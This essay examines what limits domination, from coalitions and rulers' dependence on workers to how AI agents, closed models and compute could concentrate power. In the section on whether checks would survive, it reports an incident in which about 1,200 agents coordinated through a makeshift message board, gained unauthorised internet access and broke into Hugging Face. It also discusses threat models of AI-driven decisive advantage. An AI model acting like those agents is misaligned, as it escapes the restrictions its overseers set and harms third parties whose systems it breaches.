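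Other forces work against a hegemon. Conquered people who are attached to their own identity rebel more often, which makes an empire expensive to hold. New powers may also enter from the edges of the system, as Russia and the United States did in Europe. But a system of states that already covers the Earth has no edges, so any new counterweight would have to arise within it.

*W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), a review essay on four books about the subject, published on the blog Duck of Minerva, concludes that the evidence contradicts the stronger versions of the theory. A weak version might survive if it claims only that states often try to balance, not that they will succeed. That seems right, and it applies to people as well as to states, so the weak often combine against the strong, but not reliably.

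### Communication, trust and time

People willing to resist may stay at home because they do not know that others are willing too. In a band that eats around one fire, they can find this out in an evening. In a large country, a ruler who bans meetings and opens letters can keep a majority from acting without weakening any of its members. The same difficulty in acting together is why Pettit's students do not dominate their professor.

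Even when people know that others are willing to fight, a coalition may not form, because each person would rather somebody else took the risk. Suppose 28 of the 29 ordinary members of the band have agreed to fight the strong man. By the ratio formula, they win with probability 28/30, or 93.3 per cent. If the last member joins them, this rises to 29/31, or 93.5 per cent. She would be risking a spear wound to improve the odds by a fifth of a percentage point, and if enough people reason as she does, no coalition forms.

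Groups overcome this with ties that the formula leaves out, such as kinship, shame, and the memory of who helped last time. *Collective Action for War and for Peace* describes how the Enga win the cooperation of individuals with different aims by combining practical arguments with emotional appeals and ritual. Allies must also trust each other not to take bribes or become the next master once the present one is gone. Such trust is harder for states, which may have fought one another within living memory.

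Coalitions also need time, partly because they tend to fail at first. The alliance that forced Napoleon to abdicate in 1814 was the sixth against revolutionary and Napoleonic France, and the first five had all broken up or lost. Between defeats, his enemies reformed their armies and learned not to make peace separately. They could do this because France never became strong enough to stop them from trying again. A power that pulled ahead of all its rivals within a few months might never have faced a second coalition.

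## Differences in ability once people can command AI

A band of 30 people can restrain its strongest member because he is not much stronger than the others. Whether AI changes this depends on whether it changes the differences in ability between people working unaided, between people using AI, or between people and AI systems working on their own. A tool that makes two clerks more equal in ability could still leave both helpless against someone who runs ten thousand copies of it.

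### How far apart people are without AI

Psychologists have measured differences in ability most carefully at work. Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990), in *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity*, calculated how much output varies among employees in the same job. The standard deviation was about 19 per cent of average output in simple jobs, 32 per cent in jobs of medium complexity and 48 per cent in complex ones, and it was larger in sales. According to *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998), this means that a manager or professional who outperforms 84 per cent of the others produces about 48 per cent more than the average one.

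Schmidt and Hunter call these differences large, which is true for an employer choosing whom to hire, but they are tiny for someone who wants to rule. If output follows a bell curve, a one-in-a-thousand professional produces about two and a half times the average. The strong man in the band had to be 29 times as strong as anyone else to have an even chance against all the others together.

Individual output may not follow a bell curve. *The Best and the Rest* (O'Boyle and Aguinis, 2012) examined 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, and found that a few people far outperformed everyone else. But success in these fields partly comes from earlier success, since a famous singer gets more airtime and a famous scientist gets more money and students. Higher output also doesn't bring a matching advantage in physical force. A scientist with thirty times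 as many papers as her colleagues could not overpower thirty of them. Napoleon was a much better general than most of his opponents, but he still needed hundreds of thousands of soldiers.

### When AI narrows the gaps between its users

Workplace studies from 2023 onwards mostly found that AI helped weaker workers most. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) summarises the best-known studies. When a company gave its 5,172 customer-support staff an AI assistant, they resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour on average. Novices and less skilled staff improved by 30 to 34 per cent, and the most experienced hardly at all. In a study of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, AI improved the work of the initially weaker consultants by about 43 per cent and that of the top half by 17 per cent, on tasks that the AI could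 do well.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combined three trials with 4,867 software developers. Those with an AI assistant completed 26 per cent more tasks, and less experienced developers gained more. The standard error was about 10 percentage points, so the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 46 per cent.

Those assistants were primitive by the standards of 2026, but some newer trials have had similar results. In late 2025, Cruces and colleagues asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to answer an email from an imaginary boss by diagnosing a business problem and proposing a solution. They gave a randomly chosen group an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Without it, the better-educated participants scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than the less educated. With it, the gap was 0.139, about a quarter as large. When everyone then answered further questions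 without AI, the gap among those who had used the assistant was 0.200.

AI agents can narrow differences in ability even more. In the experiment in *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), nearly everyone who used a coding agent did well on the first task, whatever their background, while among chatbot users the better programmers still did better. But the agent users scored much lower on questions about the code they had just produced, so their equal performance depended on continuing to have the agent.

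AI can also narrow a gap by making the best performers do worse. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, which gave randomly chosen customer-service agents an AI assistant that suggested diagnoses and solutions. Customers gave the weaker agents higher ratings but the top fifth lower ones, and more of the top agents' customers came back within three days with the same problem. These agents handled several chats at once, and with the assistant they spent longer away from each one, which may be why their service got worse.

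### When AI widens them

In Google's trial of its AI tutor in Sierra Leone, by contrast, students who started ahead gained more. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classrooms, half of which used the tutor in two lessons a week for about eight weeks. Scores rose by an average of 0.258 standard deviations in the classrooms with the tutor. The effect was 0.195 larger for each standard deviation higher a student had started. On that estimate, a student who began one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, and one who began one below gained about 0.06. Google notes that new educational technology often widens gaps, and suspects that motivation and reading were barriers for weaker students.

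Unlike the workplace studies, the trial measured what students had learned rather than what they could produce using the AI. Its findings are perhaps more worrying, because they suggest that AI may eventually make people less equal even when they are not using it.

In other studies of work, the strongest performers gained most. In Kenya, an AI adviser for small businesses had no significant effect on average, but owners who had been doing well did better and those who had been doing badly did worse. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) tracked the use of AI in software across the world. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that beginners used AI for 37 per cent of their code and experienced programmers for 27 per cent, but only the experienced programmers became more productive.

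Agents have not removed the advantage of knowing the subject. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent. Novices' sessions ended in verified success 15 per cent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for people of at least intermediate skill. The agent also wrote about five times as much in response to a typical instruction from an expert as to one from a novice. The expertise that mattered was in the problem at hand, such as accounting, and people in other occupations did nearly as well as software engineers. Anthropic used its own model to rate both people's expertise and their success, so some of the link may come from how the model classified the transcripts.

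*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) reports an experiment in which people used AI to study a technical subject. Skill at questioning the AI and checking its answers predicted who gained from it, and people without this skill gained little or even did worse. Grades and prior knowledge did not predict who gained.

*Verified, not generated* (2026) suggests that AI narrows gaps in ability when it is reliable at the task or supplies expertise that weaker users lack, and widens them when users must judge for themselves which of its answers to accept. This rule fits most of these results. The support staff could mostly follow good suggestions, whereas the Kenyan owners had to tell good business advice from bad.

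The levelling effect may not last as AI improves, even though more capable AI would need less checking. In many versions of the model in *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2026), inequality between workers falls as the technology improves and then rises again. This can happen, for example, if a job has two parts and output is a person's skill at the first multiplied by their skill at the second. An expert with a skill of 10 at each part produces 100, while a novice with a skill of 4 at each produces 16. If AI can do the first part with a skill of 10, the novice's output rises to 40 and the expert's stays at 100, so the gap shrinks from 84 to 60. If the AI's skill then rises to 30, the novice produces 120 and the expert 300, and the gap grows to 180.

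In all these trials, however, everyone in the AI group used the same tool. Lichtinger warns in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps — But Does That Mean It Reduces Inequality?* that such experiments leave out several ways AI could affect inequality. The most serious omission for the limits on domination is that, outside an experiment, some people can get a better model than others, or many more copies of it.

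### Ability that money can buy

In September 2026, OpenAI showed how much ability a company could assemble in a week. Its paper *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, which mathematicians had been trying to settle for about 90 years. The proof shows that, according to the equations, a fluid pushed by a smooth outside force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time.

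On 1 September, OpenAI set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems. After nearly 100 agents solved a related problem in about 50 hours, the company moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and later switched them to an improved version of the model. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

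Rich people have always hired others who were stronger or cleverer than themselves. But brilliant mathematicians, for example, are scarce, take decades to train, and must be persuaded to take the job. Once hired, they may leave, talk to a rival, or refuse work they dislike. OpenAI could reassign thousands of AI agents without asking any of them. Agents also need no rest, whereas Hart pointed out that even the strongest man must sleep. Once an owner can buy ability this way, his own talent matters less than his budget, provided the agents do what he wants.

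### Why 880,000 agent-hours are not 880,000 person-hours

Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours makes 880,000 agent-hours. A person working 2,000 hours a year would take 440 years to work that many hours, but this doesn't mean OpenAI got the equivalent of 440 years of a mathematician's work.

Multiplying 10,000 agents by 88 hours is rough even as a count of agents' time. It overstates the time this group worked, because some agents joined partway through. It also leaves out the work of other groups that tried other approaches, even though OpenAI used the best ideas from across the groups to guide the one that succeeded.

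An hour of an agent's time also has no fixed equivalent in human time. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) roughly equate one day of a researcher's work with 500,000 tokens of output, tokens being the pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. OpenAI's agents used approximately 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes, which would equal 260,000 researcher-days, or about 1,000 working years. But Chan and colleagues say their rate could be ten times too high or too low, so the range is 100 to 10,000 years. They also based the rate on AI research tasks that fit into a working day, so it may be a poor guide to a proof of this kind.

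The time a proof takes also doesn't fall in proportion to the number of people working on it. Some steps have to wait for others, and 10,000 people would mostly get in one another's way, while two people with a good idea may need far less than 440 years. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's proof followed a method similar to one that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been using with AI's help. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of their progress. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw their work before it was public.

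Mathematics also suits agents unusually well because a computer can check a proof. Formalising and checking this one took 17 hours. In most other work, people have to check what agents produce, which is slow. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 software developers as they adopted successive AI tools. With autonomous agents added to the earlier tools, developers recorded 180 per cent more changes to their code but released only 30 per cent more software.

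Demirer and colleagues explain this by saying that AI's output and human effort are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. To see what such a number implies, suppose that AI's contribution *A* and human effort *H* count equally towards output *Y*:

*Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)*

If *A* and *H* both start at 1, *Y* is also 1. Doubling *A* raises output by 21 per cent, and making *A* infinite raises it by only 26 per cent, because human effort becomes the bottleneck. The equal weights are only for illustration, and the bottleneck would ease if AI learned to do the reviewing too. Until then, someone with 10,000 agents has much less than 10,000 times the power of one person in any business that needs human judgement at every step.

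### A thousand agents against 29 people

With that warning, the formula for the band of 30 shows how agents could affect coalitions. Suppose each person and each agent has a strength of 1, and a side's chance of winning is its share of the total strength. If one member has 1,000 agents, his side has a strength of 1,001.

| The other 29 people have | Their strength | His chance of winning |
|---|---:|---:|
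| No agents | 29 | 97% |
| 34 agents each | 1,015 | 50% |
| 100 agents each | 2,929 | 25% |

He would almost always win against people without agents. If the others had 100 agents each, their coalition could again usually stop him, even though he would still have ten times as many agents as any of them. They would have an even chance with about 34 each. How agents are distributed therefore matters as much as how capable they are.

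The quality of the agents matters in the same way as their number. If his agents come from a better model and each is three times as strong as one of theirs, his chance against 29 people with 100 agents each rises from 25 to 51 per cent. His opponents also still face the old difficulties of acting together. If only ten of the 29 turn up with their agents, he has an even chance even without the better model.

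### Who has access to the best models

The most capable AI models are available only inside the companies that make them. OpenAI described the model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* notes that the public could not use it. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones. According to the article, many employees no longer believed that the strongest models could be released safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

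The companies may be right to hold back a dangerous model, but keeping it to themselves also gives them an advantage over everyone else. The Navier–Stokes affair led Axios to ask what happens when the company that sells researchers their tools can also compete with them using vastly more resources. A government or rival company that depends on buying access might ask the same question.

Models with open weights do the most to narrow differences in ability, because anyone can download and run them without the maker's permission. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, December 2026) estimated that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) found a longer lag, of six to seven months, in cybersecurity, which matters more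 in a conflict. Both lags would be longer if measured against models that companies have not released.

Open weights let people run similar agents, but not in similar numbers, because each running copy needs computing power. A person with a free model and one good computer is therefore closer to the unaided villagers than to OpenAI. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimated that the largest one in operation, Colossus 2, had 946 megawatts for its computers, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. It serves a single owner, Elon Musk's AI company. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. By their exchange rate, that would be the daily work of some 20 million researchers if the models were as good as experts and cost no more to run than today's.

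The market spreads some of this power, since several companies compete to rent out their models and chips. But rented agents protect a coalition only as long as the owner keeps renting them out. In the band of 30, if the 29 had rented their agents from the man they were trying to stop, he could cut off their access.

### Whether checks on power would survive

Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, claim that existing checks on power within governments and companies, and between rival ones, hold only while nobody can "vastly out-think and out-execute the others". They fear that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that people with secret or privileged access to the best AI systems could threaten institutions, for example by persuading key decision-makers.

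As a claim about history, "only" is too strong. The United States was far richer and better armed than North Vietnam and still failed to achieve its aims, partly because the war mattered more to its enemies. But no state has out-thought its rivals in the sense that Chan and colleagues mean, because humans did the thinking on every side. The nearest cases are conquests such as those in the Americas, where local coalitions mostly failed against the invaders. These cases support the weaker claim that a large enough gap in ability would defeat most checks, and smaller gaps would defeat some.

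Whether such a gap opens depends on whether AI progress speeds itself up. Chan and colleagues measure the returns to research effort with a number, *r*. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. The central estimates for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9, though in two areas the range of uncertainty extends below 1. If *r* stayed near those estimates and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. A follower still three months behind would then be behind by two and a half years of progress at today's rate.

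Chan and colleagues give several reasons why this might not happen or might matter less. A shortage of computing power for experiments could limit progress. AI might become superhuman in mathematics and cybersecurity long before it becomes superhuman in general. New inventions would still need slow tests, factories and supplies. Capabilities might spread to others, or help defenders more than attackers.

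Beren Millidge made a more optimistic case in a December 2025 talk. He thinks most returns to intelligence diminish, so many competing AIs are more likely than one that pulls far ahead of the rest. If their power is roughly equal, they can form coalitions and punish defectors, much as people do. He grants that large gaps in power could make cooperation less valuable to the strongest AI, but points out that being "more powerful than anybody" is very different from being "more powerful than everybody".

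Suppose that a country has 30 per cent of the world's strength and no other country has as much. The ratio formula implies that, if the others did not improve, it would have to become 2.3 times as effective for an even chance of defeating all of them together, and 21 times as effective for a 90 per cent chance. A lead of a few months would not normally produce so large an advantage, although it might if progress were ten times faster, or if the country could defeat the others one at a time.

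Millidge's case is weaker on speed. He compares coalitions to natural selection, which favours species that specialise in countering one that has spread too far. But selection takes generations, and it did not stop people from hunting many large animals to extinction. Estimates of *r* above 1 also count against his claim about diminishing returns, though they are uncertain.

The coalitions are plausible, since AIs can already coordinate. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in 2026 in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, meant to work separately on cybersecurity tests, set up a makeshift message board. They gained unauthorised access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many human majorities fail to act because their members can't find out who else is willing, and these agents overcame that problem. But they all belonged to one company, and they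 were evading human restrictions rather than restraining a more powerful AI.

Even if AIs restrained one another, the balance might not protect people. It would if different AIs answered to many different people, or if the AIs cared what happened to people who had no AI of their own. Otherwise, people could be in the position of Africans in the 1880s. The European powers were able to check each other then, but at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85 they agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa without inviting any African rulers.

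## Rulers' dependence on workers, soldiers and taxpayers

Hobbes's sovereign is powerful because many people obey him, so he can do very little if they stop. Even a gifted ruler cannot harvest a province's grain, guard its border and check its tax records by himself, so he needs a great many people to work, fight, pay taxes and carry out orders. Étienne de La Boétie wrote in France around 1550 that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands of his own, and would fall if his subjects merely stopped supporting him.

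A ruler's dependence on people protects them only if they can withhold what he needs and he cannot easily force or replace them. La Boétie made refusal sound too easy. In 1860, cotton brought in more than half of the United States' export earnings, and enslaved people grew most of it. Slaveholders depended on them for nearly everything but still dominated them, because patrols, courts and troops made it very dangerous to stop work or run away.

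Rulers have often found replacements for people who stopped serving them. Britain held India largely with Indian soldiers. When most of the Indian regiments in its Bengal Army rebelled or broke up in 1857, it lost control of much of the north. It won the territory back partly by recruiting other Indians, many of them from the Punjab.

### Why a threatened elite might give people the vote

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that the rich of nineteenth-century Europe gave the vote to people who would then tax them because the rich feared revolution and poorer people would not have believed any promise short of the vote.

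An elite that takes a larger share of a country's income faces a greater risk of revolt, because people with less to lose will accept lower odds of success. Suppose that a country's income is 100 a year, and that the elite takes 50 and everyone else shares the other 50. A successful revolt would give the people all of the income, but the fighting would reduce it to 70. If failure would leave them with nothing, revolt is worth the risk only if its chance of success is above 50/70, or about 71 per cent. If the elite took 70 and left the people 30, the threshold would fall to 30/70, or about 43 per cent.

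Acemoglu and Robinson assume for simplicity that every revolt succeeds, but they vary how much it destroys. In most years a revolt would destroy everything, so nobody attempts one. Occasionally, perhaps during a slump or after a lost war, it would destroy much less. The elite must then give the people enough to prevent a revolt. Money seems a better concession to the elite than power, because they can stop paying once the danger has passed. But the people can foresee this, so the two sides face a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because both sides know that one of them will later be able and willing to break it.

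The model can be written in terms of the people's income. Let *s* be what they get each year when the elite feels safe, *d* what they get when taxes on the elite are as high as they can usefully go, and *m* what they would have after a revolt. The threat returns each year with probability *q*, and people value next year's income at β times this year's. Without giving up power, the most the elite can offer is then worth, as a yearly average,

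*d − β(1 − q)(d − s)*

If this is less than *m*, money alone will not prevent a revolt. The vote is worth more because it lets the people set taxes themselves, which gives them *d* every year.

Suppose that *s* is 50, *d* is 75, *m* is 70 and β is 0.95. If the threat arises in one year out of ten, the elite's best offer is worth about 54, which is less than *m*, so the people will revolt unless they get the vote. If it arises in nine years out of ten, the offer is worth about 73, which is more than *m*, so the elite can keep power by paying the people nearly every year. The offer becomes large enough to prevent a revolt when *q* reaches about 79 per cent.

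People who can threaten revolt almost constantly may never get the vote, because the threat is enough to keep rulers redistributing money to them. Acemoglu and Robinson think this helps explain what happened in Germany, which had by far the largest left-wing party in Europe. Its rulers built a welfare state but did not let parliament choose the government, and full democracy came only in 1919, after military defeat.

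In 1381, English rebels entered London and demanded an end to serfdom. Richard II, who was fourteen and frightened, granted them charters of freedom, but he revoked the charters less than three weeks later, when the danger had passed.

A ruler can also take back the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson's model rules this out because, they argue, it becomes hard to exclude people from politics once they have voted and formed parties. France gave all men the vote after the revolution of 1848, but an 1850 law took it from 2.8 million of them, and Louis Napoleon seized power the following year. Acemoglu and Robinson's later model, in *A Theory of Political Transitions* (1999), allows for coups. Democracy costs the rich most where inequality is greatest, so very unequal countries may swing back and forth between democracy and dictatorship.

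The model also treats the poor as a single player. Acemoglu and Robinson justify this by saying that revolutionaries could deny the spoils to anyone who stayed at home. That may be true of land, but it is hard to see how they could deny anyone the benefits of a better government. In practice, many people would leave the fighting to others.

### Whose support a ruler needs

A ruler may also be able to buy off some of the poor and ignore the rest. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, criticise Acemoglu and Robinson for leaving this out. Their approach, selectorate theory, starts from the number of supporters a leader needs. The *selectorate*, of size *S*, is everyone with a say in choosing the leader, and the *winning coalition*, of size *W*, is the members of the selectorate whose support the leader must keep. The leader can reward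 the coalition with private goods, such as cash, or with public goods, such as courts and clean water, which benefit everyone. Private goods are the cheaper way to reward a small coalition, but public goods are cheaper for a large one. Supporters are most loyal when *W* is small compared with *S*, because anyone who helps a challenger into power has only a *W/S* chance of a lasting place in the new coalition. If a dictator needs 1,000 supporters out of a selectorate of a million, that chance is one in a thousand.

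A ruler may have to please far fewer people than must work for him. A medieval king needed hundreds of thousands of peasants to grow food, but he mostly had to please barons and bishops.

### The Swing riots and the Reform Act of 1832

Britain's Great Reform Act of 1832 is a good test of whether fear of revolution leads rulers to extend the vote. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced it, said its principle was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". But politicians may exaggerate a danger to win support for a bill, so his statement is weak evidence of anyone else's motives.

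English farm labourers rose up in the Swing riots between the elections of 1830 and 1831. In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within 10 km of each of the 244 English constituencies. Each additional riot within that distance was associated with a rise of 0.47 percentage points in the share of seats won by the Whigs and Radicals, who supported reform, after controlling for earlier election results and differences in the local economy and population.

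The number of riots near a constituency did not predict its result in 1830, before most of the riots took place, and riots 50 to 75 km away made no clear difference in 1831. This suggests that the riots did not simply happen in places already turning towards the Whigs. Aidt and Franck also used the travel time from Sevenoaks, near where the riots began, to isolate the part of the riots' spread that was unrelated to local politics. This and another method gave effects two to five times as large.

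The reformers' share of seats rose from 42.9 to 56.6 per cent. By the lower estimate, the riots alone would have raised it to 48.1 per cent. Aidt and Franck call this about half of the increase, but by these figures it is closer to two-fifths.

The Act did not give the rioters the vote. It raised the electorate from 2–3 per cent of the English population to 4–6 per cent by admitting men who owned or rented property of a certain value. The Whig leaders expected these men to support aristocratic government. This looks more like a ruling group enlarging its coalition just enough to be safe than like the poor winning power, as in Acemoglu and Robinson's model.

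Members of Parliament also responded to different pressures than voters did. In March 1831 the reform bill passed an early vote in the House of Commons by 302 to 301. Aidt and Franck find in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* that petitions and public meetings influenced members more than violence did. Violence in towns had some effect, but rural riots had none. Some members also supported the bill because their areas stood to gain seats. The vote was so close that even a weak influence could have decided it. Peaceful meetings are hard to classify, though, because a large crowd also shows a government how many people might later riot.

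There is some similar evidence from Africa. Naked Capitalism's *Democracy and the Threat of Revolution* (2015) reports that droughts, by causing riots, raised the probability of democratic change by 16.7 percentage points. Droughts help in estimating the effect of riots because governments do not cause them. But droughts also reduce tax revenue and make rulers unpopular, so riots may not explain the whole effect.

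The vote's benefits to poorer people are less clear. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and close to 1 if one person has everything. The coefficient for incomes in England and Wales rose from 0.400 in 1823 to 0.627 in 1871, then fell to 0.443 in 1901. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute much of the fall to redistribution after the wider voting reforms of 1867 and 1884. But Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues later studied many countries and concluded that democracy's effects on inequality are ambiguous.

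### Weapons, railways and mass armies

Rudolf Laine, who writes about AI and political freedom, thinks how much rulers depend on people is largely determined by technology. He argues that ordinary people fare better when the technology that matters most for national power is decentralised and makes the elite and the masses need each other. Bronze weapons required rare materials, so a small military elite could own most of them and rule everyone else. Iron was common, and rulers who fought with it needed large groups of soldiers. Armoured knights later concentrated power in a small elite again, before mass-produced firearms spread it more widely. Laine adds that modern democracies developed when national power also depended on a skilled and educated workforce.

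The broad pattern is plausible, but it has large exceptions. The Assyrian kings equipped big armies with iron weapons, conquered their neighbours and deported whole populations. A ruler can also keep people from owning cheap weapons. In 1588 Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who was then unifying Japan, ordered his officials to confiscate peasants' swords and guns.

*Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) provides the best evidence that technology changed how many soldiers rulers needed. It covers thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000, with 443 cases of a country at war in a given year. Armies were on average about 2 million men larger after 1859, when France first made major use of railways in war. The share of the population under arms rose by about 2 percentage points, from an eighteenth-century average of 1.6 per cent. After 1970, when cruise missiles were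 becoming practical, the share fell back to roughly its pre-1859 level.

Before railways, an army had to live mostly off the land it marched through, so an army of several million would soon have starved. Trains could supply one that size. Precision weapons later let a state destroy distant targets with fewer soldiers. Onorato and colleagues cite evidence that states expecting war generally took control of their railways without building more track, which suggests that the desire for bigger armies did not drive railway building. They are less sure about missiles, and there were few wars between great powers after 1970 to judge from.

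Rulers who needed millions of soldiers had a reason to treat those soldiers' families better. In a paper summary reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017), Alesina, Reich and Riboni argue that from the late eighteenth century governments provided more public goods and took less for themselves so that people would accept conscription and endure war. Onorato and colleagues find no general jump in the size of armies after the French Revolution of 1789, which is a problem for the argument's timing. The First World War fits the argument better. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to most women over 30, and men who had served in the war could vote at 19.

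But dictators and absolute monarchs raised mass armies as well. Onorato and colleagues date the adoption of universal conscription to 1813 in Prussia, 1874 in Russia and 1953 in China, none of which was a democracy at the time. Hitler and Stalin each commanded many millions of soldiers. Alesina and his co-authors mention another policy that helps explain this. Governments tried to make their populations more alike and give them a shared national identity. A ruler who needs willing soldiers can improve their lives, but he can also use schools and propaganda to change what they are willing to die for, or he can force them to fight by shooting deserters.

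Soldiers sometimes refused to obey their rulers. In early 1917, troops in the Russian capital stopped firing on demonstrators and joined them, and the tsar abdicated within a week. He had depended on his soldiers for decades, but they could bring him down only when enough of them refused at the same time.

Rulers can also hire foreign soldiers, and those who did needed money more than the loyalty of people at home. In 1632, during the Thirty Years War, Sweden had about one soldier for every five inhabitants, the highest ratio before the twentieth century in Onorato and colleagues' data. It reached this ratio by hiring foreigners, who made up more than four-fifths of the troops under Swedish command in several battles near the end of the war.

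### The Black Death and serfdom

If being needed protects workers, they should fare better when they are scarce. Between 1347 and 1351, plague killed roughly a third to a half of Europeans but left land and buildings intact.

In England, the survivors asked for higher wages. Parliament responded in 1351 with the Statute of Labourers, meant to keep pay at its pre-plague level and stop workers leaving their employers. The law could not keep wages down for long, because landowners with unharvested crops had good reason to pay more than it allowed. Prices also rose at first, so the gains came slowly, but by the mid-fifteenth century a labourer's wages bought roughly twice as much as before the plague. Richard II broke his promise to abolish serfdom, but it declined anyway as serfs left for manors with better terms. By about 1500, few serfs remained.

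In much of eastern Europe, lords who were short of labour took away peasants' freedom. During the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, landowners in Poland and Prussia increasingly bound peasants to their estates and made them work more days without pay. In Russia, the law code of 1649 let landowners reclaim runaway peasants however long ago they had fled.

The economist Evsey Domar explained in 1970 why a shortage of workers might lead to serfdom. Where good land is plentiful, a free peasant can farm for himself and has no need to pay rent or work for wages. A landowner who does not work himself can then get an income only by preventing peasants from leaving. Domar recognized that England was a problem for his theory, which implied that serfdom should have grown stronger there after the plague.

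The historian Robert Brenner argued in 1976 that the outcome depended on the relative strength of lords and peasants. Western villages had long experience of managing their fields together and resisting their lords, while many villages east of the Elbe were newer and less well organised. Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky combined these ideas in a formal model in 2011. In their model, a shortage of workers makes each worker's output more valuable, which gives a lord more reason to use force. It also gives workers better alternatives, which makes force less effective. Either effect can be larger. In the west, towns and rival lords gave runaways somewhere to go, while towns in the east were fewer and weaker.

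The comparison is imperfect because eastern serfdom mostly came a century or more after the plague, and the growing grain trade gave landowners there another motive for it. But it does show that rulers and landowners who need people more may treat them worse. The English peasants benefited because they could leave and lords competed for them.

### When land mattered more than labour

In prehistoric farming, a new technology made labour less important, which allows a test in the other direction. *The Origins of Enduring Economic Inequality* (Bowles and Fochesato, 2024) collects 185 estimates of wealth inequality in western Eurasia from the end of the last ice age to the end of the Roman Empire, based on house and storeroom sizes, landholdings and goods buried with the dead.

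The earliest farmers worked with hand tools and had plenty of land, so a family's harvest depended mainly on how much work it could do. About 5,000 years ago, farmers began using ox-drawn ploughs. A family with oxen could cultivate far more land with the same number of people, so its income depended more on what it owned. In the Santa Fe Institute's 2025 announcement of the study, Bowles calls the ox and plough a "Neolithic robot".

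The average Gini coefficients for wealth follow this change:

| Type of society | Average Gini coefficient |
|---|---:|
| Hunter-gatherers | 0.307 |
| Farmers limited by labour | 0.355 |
| Farmers limited by land, without a state | 0.577 |
| Farmers limited by land, in early states | 0.706 |
| Farmers limited by land, in slave states | 0.787 |

The difference between hunter-gatherers and the first farmers could easily be chance, but the other differences are too large to be. The largest, 0.222, is between farmers limited by labour and those limited by land, and it appears before any state does. Bowles and Fochesato nevertheless think that states were necessary for inequality to last. Before then, people had sometimes used violence against neighbours who grew too rich, and a state that claimed a monopoly on violence made this much harder.

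These results support the view that people fare worse when property matters more than their work. They fit less well with the idea that being needed protects people, because slave states depended heavily on labour and were the most unequal. House sizes and grave goods also measure wealth rather than domination. In related research, Fochesato and Bowles found similar wealth inequality in the Ottoman Empire and in modern democracies, although citizens of a democracy have far more protection against their government than a sultan's subjects had.

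### Rulers who live on oil

Every ruler so far has needed other people, but some governments with large oil revenues have relied very little on taxpayers. A few thousand workers, often foreigners, can produce most of these countries' income. Oil states are therefore the closest historical test of how rulers might behave if AI replaced many of their workers and soldiers.

In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross examined data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even outside the Middle East. He suggested that governments with oil money can keep taxes low, which weakens the demand for a say in how they spend it, and can pay for larger security forces. Oil wealth may also do less than industry to create the educated, specialised workforce that often presses for democracy.

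In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the claim that oil makes countries less democratic. Oil-rich countries may have been authoritarian for other reasons, such as a long history of weak institutions, and comparing them with other countries cannot easily separate these reasons from the effect of oil. They therefore used data from 1800 to 2006 to test whether each country became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals. They found no general tendency for this to happen, and in some tests resource wealth was associated with slightly more democracy.

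Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that foreign companies had kept much of the profit from oil until governments took over their oil industries in the 1970s. When they looked at the later period separately, oil did seem to make dictatorships last longer. Their reply makes sense, because oil can free a ruler from depending on his people only if he gets the money. But it leaves only a few decades of evidence, and many other things changed during them.

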